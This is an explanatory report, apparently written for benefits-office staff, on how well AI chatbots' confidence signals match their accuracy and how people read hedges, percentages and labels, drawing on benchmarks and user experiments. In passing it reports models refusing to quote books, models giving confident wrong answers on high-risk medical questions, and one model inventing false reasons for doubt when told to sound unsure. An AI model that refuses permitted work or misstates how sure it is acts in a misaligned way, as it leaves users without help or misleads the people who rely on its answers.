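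The human comparison comes from only one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Some models refused to quote words from books, mostly for copyright reasons, and the researchers scored each refusal as a guess at 25%. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of questions, so its score partly reflects a content rule.

### High confidence in harmful answers

A test that counts all errors equally can hide the ones that matter most to a client or patient. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 text-only radiology questions. A radiologist marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if someone acted on them. The test covers 34 models that a hospital could run on its own computers, so its results are not direct evidence about GPT or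 Claude. Its confidence scores measure how much a model's sampled answers agree, not the percentages a model states.

When the models answered from memory, their confidence averaged 94.9% on right answers and 87.8% on high-risk wrong ones. High-risk errors made up 12.0% of all answers, and those with at least 80% confidence made up 8.0% of all answers. A tool that flagged only answers below 80% confidence would therefore have missed about two-thirds of the high-risk errors.

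Giving the models a short, correct explanation written by clinicians raised accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1% and cut high-risk errors to 2.6%, but confidence in the remaining high-risk errors was still 85.4%. Real tools can't rely on having such an explanation, because the clinicians wrote it knowing the right answer. With ordinary retrieval from a radiology reference site, accuracy was 76.0%, and 5.7% of answers were confident high-risk errors. A system that searched in several steps and wrote a report for the model raised accuracy to 78.1%, but confident high-risk errors rose to 8.0%, the same as with no documents, so a buyer comparing only accuracy would have chosen the system with more of these errors.

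Asking another chatbot for a second opinion may not help with the most troublesome questions. On each of the 15 worst, between 53% and 97% of the models made a high-risk error when answering from memory. In groups of three models, all three chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions.

### A percentage or a category

The way a tool asks for confidence can change the confidence reported, even when the answer stays the same. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, found an example in child welfare. They asked models to write code that predicts which children would come to harm if a hotline worker took no action on a report. Past records are misleading here, since some children did well only because they received services. Code that ignores this can rate a child who needs help as low-risk.

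The researchers then asked each model how confident it was that its choice of records avoided this distortion. They asked separately for a percentage and for a category from "very confident" to "not at all confident", each time after the same conversation. In either case, the model could reply "N/A" if its code made no attempt to deal with the problem.

Across 1,260 responses from six models, the models replied "N/A" 424 times when asked for their confidence as a percentage. This reply was more common when the code was flawed. Among responses that the researchers could classify, the models gave it for 75% of those with flawed code and 13% of those with sound code. But in 331 of the 424 cases, the same model gave a confidence category when asked for one instead, and in another 36 it gave both a category and "N/A". Only four times did a model give a percentage but reply with "N/A" alone when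 asked for a category.

Some of the categories may have been low, so the warning may not always have disappeared. The two questions also worded the "N/A" option differently, so Zhang and Coston can't attribute the change to the scale alone. They were not testing calibration, and they used a task for a data analyst rather than a caseworker. Still, a developer who replaces a percentage with friendlier labels could remove a useful warning without noticing.

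Even rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can also shift a model's confidence scores. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models to rate fixed answers to 100 trivia questions using different wordings of the same prompt. The scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Under a rule that accepted answers rated 80% or higher, the rewording changed the decision for 4% to 9% of answers.

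### One hundred open conjectures

Research mathematics is far from benefits work, but it shows what happens to a very capable model's confidence on extremely hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model estimated its chance of settling each one, then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13, eight because someone had already solved them and five because the statement was faulty.

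The model settled nine of the remaining 87 conjectures, each with a computer-checked proof, although some of the proofs assume certain geometric facts. This is a remarkable mathematical result, but the forecasts were very poor. The average stated probability was 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes, while the actual success rate was 10.3%. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that would have resulted from stating 50% for every conjecture.

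| Stated probability | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

The probabilities were better for ranking the conjectures than for estimating their success rates. The AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 conjectures rated at 75% or more had a success rate of 23.5%, compared with 7.1% for the rest. The researchers conclude that the probabilities can help mathematicians choose which problems to try.

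This is plausible, but nine successes are too few to establish it. Some of the nine also relied on the same ideas, such as three about one kind of surface. When the researchers allowed for such links, using a slightly larger set of 92 conjectures, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance. The model may also have put more effort into the problems it rated highly. The overconfidence is far too large for these limitations to explain. It often arose because the model found a way to reduce a conjecture to a simpler problem and treated that as nearly a proof.

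### The newest models on AA-Omniscience

None of these studies covers the strongest models available in December 2026. The best public evidence on those models comes from the AA-Omniscience benchmark, which tests whether models answer or decline rather than what confidence they state. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in areas including law, health and business. The main score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones.

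Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen quickly. When it launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By April 2026, the top score was 33. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 67. The company keeps some questions private, and models score almost the same on those as on the public ones, so memorising the public questions can't explain much of the progress.

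Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it must get about 12% wrong and decline or only partly answer about 9%. Roughly one in eight of its full answers is therefore wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right, is above 50%. If three points were deducted for each wrong answer, as a benefits office might choose to do, its score would be about 43.

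Much of the improvement therefore comes from greater knowledge. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5's net score was seven points higher than its predecessor's, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Other developers have made their models more cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the current version of the test, at 4%.

The hallucination rate can mislead on its own. On an earlier version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can reach a rate that low by declining to answer nearly every question, which would be of little use to a caseworker. An office should consider the rate together with accuracy.

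### Testing a tool on an office's own questions

Public tests are useful for ruling out models. An office would have had reason to avoid Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for any tool that displays the model's own percentages, and the AA-Omniscience figures show which models tend to guess. But the office can't use a public test to determine how often answers marked "90%" will be correct in its own tool, because calibration depends on the mix of questions.

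Suppose a chatbot displays 92% confidence on routine benefits questions and gets 97% of them right, but displays 85% on hard ones and gets 60% right. In an office where nine in ten questions are routine, its confidence averages 91% and it is right 93% of the time, so it appears slightly underconfident. In an office where half the questions are hard, the same chatbot averages 88.5% confidence but is right 78.5% of the time. Experienced caseworkers probably answer the routine questions themselves and save the hard ones for the chatbot, which would make real use more like the second case. Tests should therefore use questions that staff actually ask the chatbot.

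Calibration varies even within one narrow job. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) had models mark students' answers and state their confidence. For the smaller models, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.16 to 0.22 across three collections of answers. Such differences are likely to be wider when the correct answer depends on local rules. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, including questions on voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, but Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes chatbots that presented outdated information as current, or rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A single round of testing could miss errors that appear on some days but not others.

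The office should also test the finished tool rather than the model named in the sales material. Retrieval, hidden instructions and the wording of the confidence request all affect the result. The model that answers can also change from question to question. In Artificial Analysis (2026), an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions put to Claude Fable 5.

For each question, staff need to record the answer, the confidence signal on the screen and whether the answer was right under the rules in force that day. A hundred questions will expose a large problem but won't give precise figures. If the tool shows 90% on 60 answers and 48 are right, accuracy in that group is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 88%. That is enough to show that 90% is too high, but not to decide what figure should replace it. With 300 answers in the group and the same accuracy, the interval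 narrows to between 75% and 84%. The office should look separately at hard questions and at errors that would cause a client to lose money or food, because a good average can hide problems with both. It should test again whenever the supplier introduces a new model or the rules change.

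## What people believe about an answer: experiments by UC Irvine and by Copenhagen and Meta

A confidence signal can help a caseworker only if it changes what she believes about the answer. Two groups have measured these beliefs, one at the University of California, Irvine, and one at the University of Copenhagen and Meta. Their main results are about what people believe rather than what they do. A person who doubts an answer may still pass it on, and only experiments that record decisions, such as those with medical questions, can show whether she does.

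### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared three models' internal confidence with people's estimates of how likely the models' answers were to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on ten subjects, from high-school to professional level. A small version of GPT-4o gave short answers to 336 trivia questions. For the multiple-choice questions, internal confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen letter. For the trivia questions, it was P(True), which is based on the model's judgement of its own answer.

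In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They were native English speakers in the US, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Like non-expert workers, most had no expert knowledge of the subjects, but no client depended on them.

The calibration gap is the difference between the calibration error of people's estimates and that of the model's internal confidence. The discrimination gap is the same difference for AUROC. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the explanations indicated the model's confidence level.

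| Measure | Model | Internal confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, reworded explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

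With ordinary explanations, the calibration gap was 0.160 for GPT-3.5 and 0.137 for PaLM 2, mostly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy. For GPT-4o it was only 0.024. The discrimination gap was large for all three models, between 0.144 and 0.188. People's estimates were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about six times in ten, compared with at least seven times in ten for the models' internal confidence.

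Some of the overestimation probably comes from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked them to cover all levels of internal confidence, which included more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. Someone who accurately expected 85% on the larger sample would therefore have overestimated its accuracy in the experiment. This doesn't explain the discrimination gap, because adding the same amount to every estimate leaves their order unchanged.

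The explanations were also one-sided, because the researchers gave each model its own answer and asked it to explain that answer. They suspect that in ordinary use, too, the words that follow an answer tend to support it.

The researchers found no evidence that people who felt knowledgeable about a subject were better at telling GPT-3.5's right answers from its wrong ones. People who expected to get more than half the questions on a subject right had an AUROC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others. A caseworker who feels familiar with a programme should probably not rely on that feeling to catch the chatbot's errors.

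These models are old, but their internal scores are still typical. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that AUROC clusters between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. The Irvine data cannot show whether people read a 2026 chatbot's explanations any better.

### What rewording the explanations changed

For the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations in nine styles, combining three levels of confidence with three lengths. Each explanation began with some version of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The 179 participants gave clearly higher estimates at each higher level of expressed confidence.

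UC Irvine (2025) said in its announcement that the wording was linked to the model's internal confidence, but the researchers made this link only after collecting participants' estimates. Each question had appeared about equally often in every style, so a model could sound sure of an answer to which it gave a low probability. The researchers then kept only the estimates for which the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept estimates for "not sure" answers when internal confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" answers between 65% and 75%, and "sure" answers above that.

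In the remaining estimates, the calibration gap fell to 0.046 for GPT-3.5 and 0.071 for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o, people's estimates were better calibrated than the model's own score. The discrimination gap shrank to between 0.057 and 0.094. So people can recognize a model's uncertainty if the wording expresses it, and much of what they miss in ordinary explanations is missed because the explanations leave it out.

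The size of the improvement is less certain, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's ECE was 0.203 and their AUROC was 0.649, so a little over half of the improvement remained. The developer of a benefits tool would have to fix the cut-offs in advance and should expect a smaller improvement than the table shows.

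Before the researchers filtered the estimates, the hedges had no connection to internal confidence, and average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and the statement of confidence. People followed the hedges anyway, as participants did in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues.

Telling a model to sound unsure can also make it give bad reasons for doubt. In one question, a moving cart hits a second cart and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the two then have the same velocity. When told to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts stuck together. A caseworker who read a hedge like this about a benefit rule could be left with a new false belief as well as a doubt. The shortest style avoids this problem because it gives no reasons.

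On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer after giving their estimate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence did not improve their choices. They could see which answers were doubtful but had no better ones. A caseworker is better off because she can open the manual or ask a colleague, if she has time.

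### Longer explanations raised confidence in the same answers

The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The barest style gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. People thought an answer more likely to be right when it came with a long explanation than a short one, and with a short one than none. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning that the data were 25 times as probable if length had an effect as if it had none. For short explanations against none, it was over 100.

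The extra words did not make the answers more accurate, since people judged the same set of answers at every length. Length changed how readily people accepted answers in general, but not how well they told right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC figures were 0.54 and 0.57). So asking a chatbot to be brief would lower a caseworker's belief in its right answers as well as its wrong ones. That may still be worthwhile in an office where staff believe chatbots too readily, and it saves reading time.

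### Rival readings of "85% confident"

A percentage seems to avoid the vagueness of words. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked people what they thought one meant. Their paper combines eight interviews, a survey and a large experiment, all from the spring and early summer of 2025. Four of its six authors list an affiliation with Meta, which makes its own chatbot, and two of them note that they did the work while employed there.

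The eight interviewees were Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. Each spent an hour discussing mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects. All wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence measured, and several changed their interpretation during the interview.

The table applies the readings to the earlier question about an aunt's $200 gift. It assumes that the chatbot answers in a paragraph, cites the state manual and shows "85% confident".

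| Reading of "85% confident" | What the caseworker would conclude |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | About 15 in 100 such answers are wrong, so this one may need checking |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | Roughly one statement in seven is wrong, and she should find it |
| 85% of the answer comes from the cited source | The rest came from somewhere else |
| Most sources agree | There is some dispute about the rule |
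| The system has already verified the answer | She doesn't need to check |

The last reading is the dangerous one. One interviewee said, "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that", so a signal meant to direct this person's checking would have replaced it. Others used confidence as developers would hope, to decide how much research to do themselves. Interviews with eight young people show that all of these readings occur, but not how common each one is.

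Each of the readings is understandable. A tool that scores how well a retrieved passage supports its answer displays something close to the third, and a score based on agreement can resemble the fourth. The worker cannot know which kind of score she is seeing unless the tool labels it.

Weather forecasts raise the same problem. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked members of the public what such a forecast means. Forecasters mean that it rains on about three in ten days with similar conditions. In each of the European cities in the study, people rated that meaning the least appropriate of those offered. They preferred "30% of the time", followed by "in 30% of the area". Gigerenzer and colleagues concluded that experts need to say what class of events the percentage refers to. A benefits tool could do that with a line such as "of the last 100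 answers marked 85%, 83 were right", if its developer has kept the records. Warren and colleagues also recommend explaining what a score represents, but they did not test an explanation.

Replacing the number with a phrase makes the stated confidence vague again. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had native speakers of seven languages read AI answers with 80 expressions of confidence per language. For each expression, readers gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to put on its answer. An individual reader's range averaged 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the least certain phrases than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read less into the most certain ones.

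The real disagreement may be larger, because Terranova and colleagues dropped readers who gave a confident phrase a minimum below 40% or a doubtful one a maximum above 60%. They started with only ten readers per language, and this rule removed three of the Hindi speakers. Those three may not have been paying attention, but a tool's users will include people who read phrases in unusual ways. An organisation that translates a tool for community health workers would need to test its hedges again in the new language.

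### What people say they check

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, in a sample balanced by age, gender, race and education. Of these, 94.7% said they verify AI answers sometimes but not always, while 39 people said they never do and 14 said they always do. This looks much better than the three quarters in the survey by Kelley and colleagues, but the standard for verifying was probably lower. The questions listed seven kinds of check, including discussing the topic with a friend, and doing any one of them occasionally would seem to count.

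The most common checks were searching online, reviewing the sources the AI gave and seeing what other people had said about the topic. Asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common. Yet 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health or medical advice, and 77% said the same about legal matters. People may want a confidence signal but not think to ask for one, or they may doubt what the chatbot would say about its own confidence.

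About four in five respondents had noticed at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous month, and 95.4% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy. The experiment that followed tested this ability on a small scale.

### One answer in six displays

In the experiment, 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. Then they rated how accurate the answer was, how much they would trust the chatbot, and whether it gave them enough information to judge. On the next screen they learned whether the answer was right, and they rated the chatbot again.

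The screenshot came in one of six displays:

| Display | High-confidence version | Low-confidence version |
|---|---|---|
| No indicator | – | – |
| Label | Small label under the answer | Small label under the answer |
| Bubble | The same label in a separate chat bubble | The same label in a separate chat bubble |
| Percentage | 85% | 30% |
| Source icons | – | – |
| Source icons and a sentence | For example, that plant experts agree | For example, that few sources give these instructions |

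Each of the three topics had a right and a wrong answer. The wrong gardening answer was to water a snake plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight. The wrong physics answer came from multiplying force by mass instead of dividing, and was four times the block's true acceleration. The wrong medical answer was to start a patient on 500 mg of the blood-pressure drug labetalol twice daily, five times the correct dose. The version each person saw was random, so wrong answers carried high confidence about as often as right ones.

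People who saw a confidence signal rated the accuracy of answers on a scale from 1 to 5, giving an average of 3.77 to those shown with high confidence and 3.62 to those shown with low confidence. Both averages were above 3, which meant "partially accurate". The difference between seeing a signal and seeing none was no clearer than the difference between high and low confidence. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two of the six displays differed significantly on perceived accuracy.

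Right answers also averaged 3.77 in this group, and wrong ones 3.62, so a randomly assigned label affected people's beliefs about as much as whether the answer was right. Some of the wrong answers contain correct parts, such as the temperature range for the snake plant. A rating of 3 or 4 is therefore sometimes understandable, though it is harder to defend for a fivefold overdose.

Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, percentages got the lowest trust of the six displays before people learned whether the answer was right, significantly below both the small label and the source icons. Interview preferences are therefore a poor guide to how people will react to a display. Lower trust is not a flaw in a display, though, when so many of the answers are wrong.

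People rated medical answers as less accurate than answers on other topics. Warren and colleagues write that confidence signals seemed to have less effect on medical questions, but their analysis of perceived accuracy found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level. Both the right and wrong medical answers advised people to consult a professional, even in the version with no indicator. This advice may partly explain the lower ratings.

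### Trust after a confident error

Once people knew whether the answer was right, its correctness affected their trust far more than the type of display, which no longer had a significant effect. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. Poelitz and colleagues summarise earlier work by Rechkemmer and Yin, which similarly showed that stated confidence affects whether people believe an AI is correct, but that the accuracy people observe has a stronger effect on whether they accept its advice.

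Displays can still matter. A prediction about an answer loses its value once someone reveals the answer, but the caseworker has to advise her client before that happens. The ratings people gave before the reveal are therefore closer to her situation.

An error shown with high confidence reduced trust more than one shown with low confidence. One interviewee had said that a confident error would make him very angry and that he would probably stop using AI, but the measured effect was much milder. Across right and wrong answers together, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence display and 0.41 after a low-confidence one. The extra loss of trust from a confident error was statistically significant but tiny compared with the loss from the error itself. Part of the extra loss may be arithmetic, since high confidence had raised people's expectations and left more room for a drop. People's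 willingness to use the chatbot again did not depend on the type of display.

An older experiment tested how trust develops over a series of answers, which a single answer cannot show. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people play a betting game with 60 questions about fictional things, so nobody could know or look up the answers. For each question, people saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned whether they were correct. For one group, the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether its answers were right throughout. A second group saw ten questions with reliable confidence, then five wrong answers with high confidence, then 45 more questions with reliable confidence. A third group saw five right answers with low confidence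 in place of the five wrong ones.

After the five confident errors, people bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the group that saw none. They also judged the AI correctly less often, 78% of the time compared with 89%. The effect lasted for most of the game, even though the AI's confidence was again a good guide to its accuracy. Some of this caution was sensible, because a person who has just seen five confident errors cannot know that they have stopped.

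When Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors, one error had no clear effect on later bets, while three lowered them. Warren and colleagues found a steep fall after one error, probably because their participants had seen only the screenshot, whereas the betting players had seen ten well-labelled answers before the error. People using a new office tool also have no earlier answers to judge it by, so a confident mistake could do the most harm to its reputation in the first week.

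Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should prefer cautious confidence signals, since people punish confident errors more. In the betting game, however, understated confidence also reduced earnings. People who saw no miscalibrated answers earned 5.2 cents per question afterwards, compared with 4.2 cents for those who saw right answers given with low confidence and 4.0 cents for those who saw confident errors. The low-confidence group kept more trust than the confident-error group, as their higher betting showed, but earned only slightly more. In benefits work, a wrong answer can do far more harm than an unnecessary check, which would still favour some caution.

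### Why the two studies found effects of different sizes

In Irvine, changing a few words brought people's beliefs much closer to the truth. In the Copenhagen and Meta experiment, confidence signals barely moved them. A rough calculation puts the two on the same scale. If ratings follow a bell curve, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{difference in means}}{\sqrt{2} \times \text{standard deviation}}\right)$$

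where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Warren and colleagues' right and wrong answers differed by 0.155 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.91, which gives an AUROC of about 0.55. Now suppose that every right answer had carried high confidence and every wrong one low confidence. The effects of the label and of correctness would then add up to about 0.31 points, and the AUROC would be about 0.59. Even perfect labels would thus have left people roughly where the Irvine participants were with ordinary explanations. With reworded explanations, the Irvine participants reached 0.65 to 0.69, although the wording reflected an internal confidence that was itself far from perfect.

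Part of the difference is statistical. The Irvine figures compare each person's estimates with one another, while the calculation above compares estimates from different people. Some people give high ratings to everything, which makes the difference between right and wrong answers harder to see in that calculation.

The number of answers probably matters more. Someone who reads 40 explanations, some beginning "I am sure" and others "I am not sure", soon notices that the wording varies and can use it to rank them. Someone who sees one screenshot marked "low confidence" doesn't know how often the chatbot's answers get that label. Repetition can also exaggerate an effect, because participants who keep seeing the same phrases may guess what the experiment is about and respond accordingly. A caseworker who uses a chatbot every day also sees the phrases repeatedly but isn't in an experiment, so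 her reactions might fall between those of the two groups.

The experiments also differed in how much they drew attention to the doubt. The Irvine participants had to put a probability on every answer, and the doubt came at the start of the text they were judging. Warren and colleagues' participants looked at a static picture and had no decision to make, and most of the signals were below the answer. Placement probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results, though, because the sentences of doubt within the answer did not work significantly better than the labels. Those sentences were fairly mild, and the one for the physics question, which mentioned possible disagreement "in the math world", was not very believable.

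Warren and colleagues had 17 times as many participants as the Irvine study, so the small effects they found are unlikely to be due to chance. They also balanced their sample to resemble US adults who use AI. The Irvine groups had between 39 and 60 people each. Both studies drew on Americans who had signed up for online research, and neither recruited people to judge answers in their own line of work.

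Neither experiment gave participants extended experience with an accurate signal. Both set the chatbot's expressed confidence at random, and the Irvine team selected the matching cases only afterwards. A participant who had learned to ignore the signal would have been right to do so. An office that installs a well-calibrated display might see stronger effects than Warren and colleagues did, once staff have learned that answers marked 30% are wrong more often than not. Staff can learn this only if someone tells them which answers were wrong, which may take months in benefits work.

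## Medical-question experiments: hedges, scores and coloured words

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) used medical questions to test whether expressing doubt about an AI's answer changes what people do with it. They chose eight yes-or-no questions that most laypeople can't answer and that a web search doesn't immediately answer. The AI's answers, with links to sources, came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four were right and four were wrong, so someone who always agreed with the AI would score 50%. Later researchers adapted this design.

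### "I'm not sure, but…" and "It's not clear, but…"

The 404 participants were Americans who do small paid jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and they could use any source they liked. One group saw the AI's answers without hedges, a second saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", a third saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", and a fourth had no AI. In the second and third groups, a random half of the answers had hedges, so hedges did not indicate whether an answer was right.

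| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Correct overall | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |

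An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group without hedges. The researchers did not plan the split between right and wrong AI answers in advance and did not test it for significance. The percentages are estimates from statistical models, so the rows for right and wrong answers don't average exactly to the overall figure.

First-person hedges raised accuracy by nine points. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not significant. The hedges were placed at random, so they couldn't show which answers were wrong. They most likely helped by making people check. Participants in the first-person group reported doing their own web search on 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Based on group averages, *d′*, a signal detection measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.76 without hedges and 1.24 with first-person ones. People who saw first-person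 hedges were also more willing to reject answers in general.

Within the same group, people were less accurate with hedged answers than with unhedged ones when the AI was right, but more accurate when it was wrong. Impersonal hedges lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% on questions the AI got right and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% on questions it got wrong. First-person hedges lowered accuracy by about three points when the AI was right and raised it by eight when it was wrong.

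These figures suggest that an impersonal hedge improves accuracy only if more than about 43% of the hedged answers are wrong, assuming that both kinds of error matter equally and that people react as they did here. For a first-person hedge, the threshold is roughly 30%. With the caseworker's first chatbot, hedging would help on the 60% answers, since three of the five were wrong, but not on the 90% answers, since only one in five was wrong.

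First-person hedges also seem to have affected how people treated answers without hedges. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group were correct on 43.6% of questions, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. The figure for the impersonal group was 32.8%, so impersonal hedges affected only the answers they came with. Participants' explanations fit this pattern. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources, which gives less reason to doubt the AI's other answers.

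The exact phrase may matter more than the pronoun. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 4% of those that began "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's". Both phrases are blunter than "it's not clear, but it seems like".

First-person hedges made people less willing to use the AI, though people still thought it was just as competent and honest. One participant said it was "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust ...". This was a sensible reaction because the AI was wrong half the time.

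The people without AI did best. About 93% of their answers drew on their own web search, compared with 19% in the group that saw the AI's answers without hedges. The AI was wrong half the time, which is true of few tools, so this result does not show that AI help is generally harmful. The table implies that, if people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, those who saw unhedged answers would do better than those without AI once the AI was right about 75% of the time. With first-person hedges, the AI would need to be right only 58% of the time.

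### One score, a map of the reasoning or coloured words

A two-paragraph answer can contain a dozen claims, and a hedge at the start doesn't show which are doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail about uncertainty helps. Their 192 participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, most with degrees and none with a medical job. They answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was again wrong on four. Each of the model's answers listed sources and appeared beside a Google search panel.

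One answer wrongly stated that US regulators had approved the drug spironolactone for acne. A careful reader could have caught the error without leaving the page, because the answer's list of sources included the title "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne", and "off-label" means a use that regulators have not approved.

All participants saw the same answers, but the four groups of 48 saw different signals:

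- **No signal.**
- **One score.** A red bar under the answer showed a percentage such as "Uncertainty: 55.0%", which the model had stated.
- **A map.** A diagram put the main claim in one box and the arguments for and against it in others, each with its own uncertainty score.
- **Coloured words.** Words to which the model had given a low probability had a red background, darker for lower probabilities. Participants could point at a word to see its score and use a slider to choose how many words to colour.

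| | No signal | One score | Map | Coloured words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Correct overall | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |

No display improved accuracy, and the small differences in that row are not significant. Coloured words raised agreement with the AI by about six points both when it was right and when it was wrong, so people accepted more answers without becoming better at judging them. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the colours gave local reassurance. That is plausible, because most words in a fluent answer are highly probable and only a few are marked red. Readers may assume the rest has been checked. Some participants said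 the colours guided their attention, while others called them "visual noise". The study tested many outcomes, so the rise in agreement needs replicating before it is treated as a general effect of coloured words.

People checked answers less when they saw the map. They clicked a link on 32% of answers, compared with 56% without a signal, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Twelve of the 48 people in the map group did no checking, compared with five in the group with one score and four in the group with coloured words. The researchers warn that people may treat a tidy diagram of the reasoning as a substitute for looking outside the tool. A caseworker might similarly read a chatbot's arguments for its own answer instead of checking the manual.

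However, the people with the map cut their searches unevenly. They searched on 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones, while people without a signal showed no significant difference. The map may therefore have removed mostly unnecessary searches, which would explain why agreement with wrong answers stayed the same. It did not save time, perhaps because people spent the time reading it.

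### Why a good score did not help

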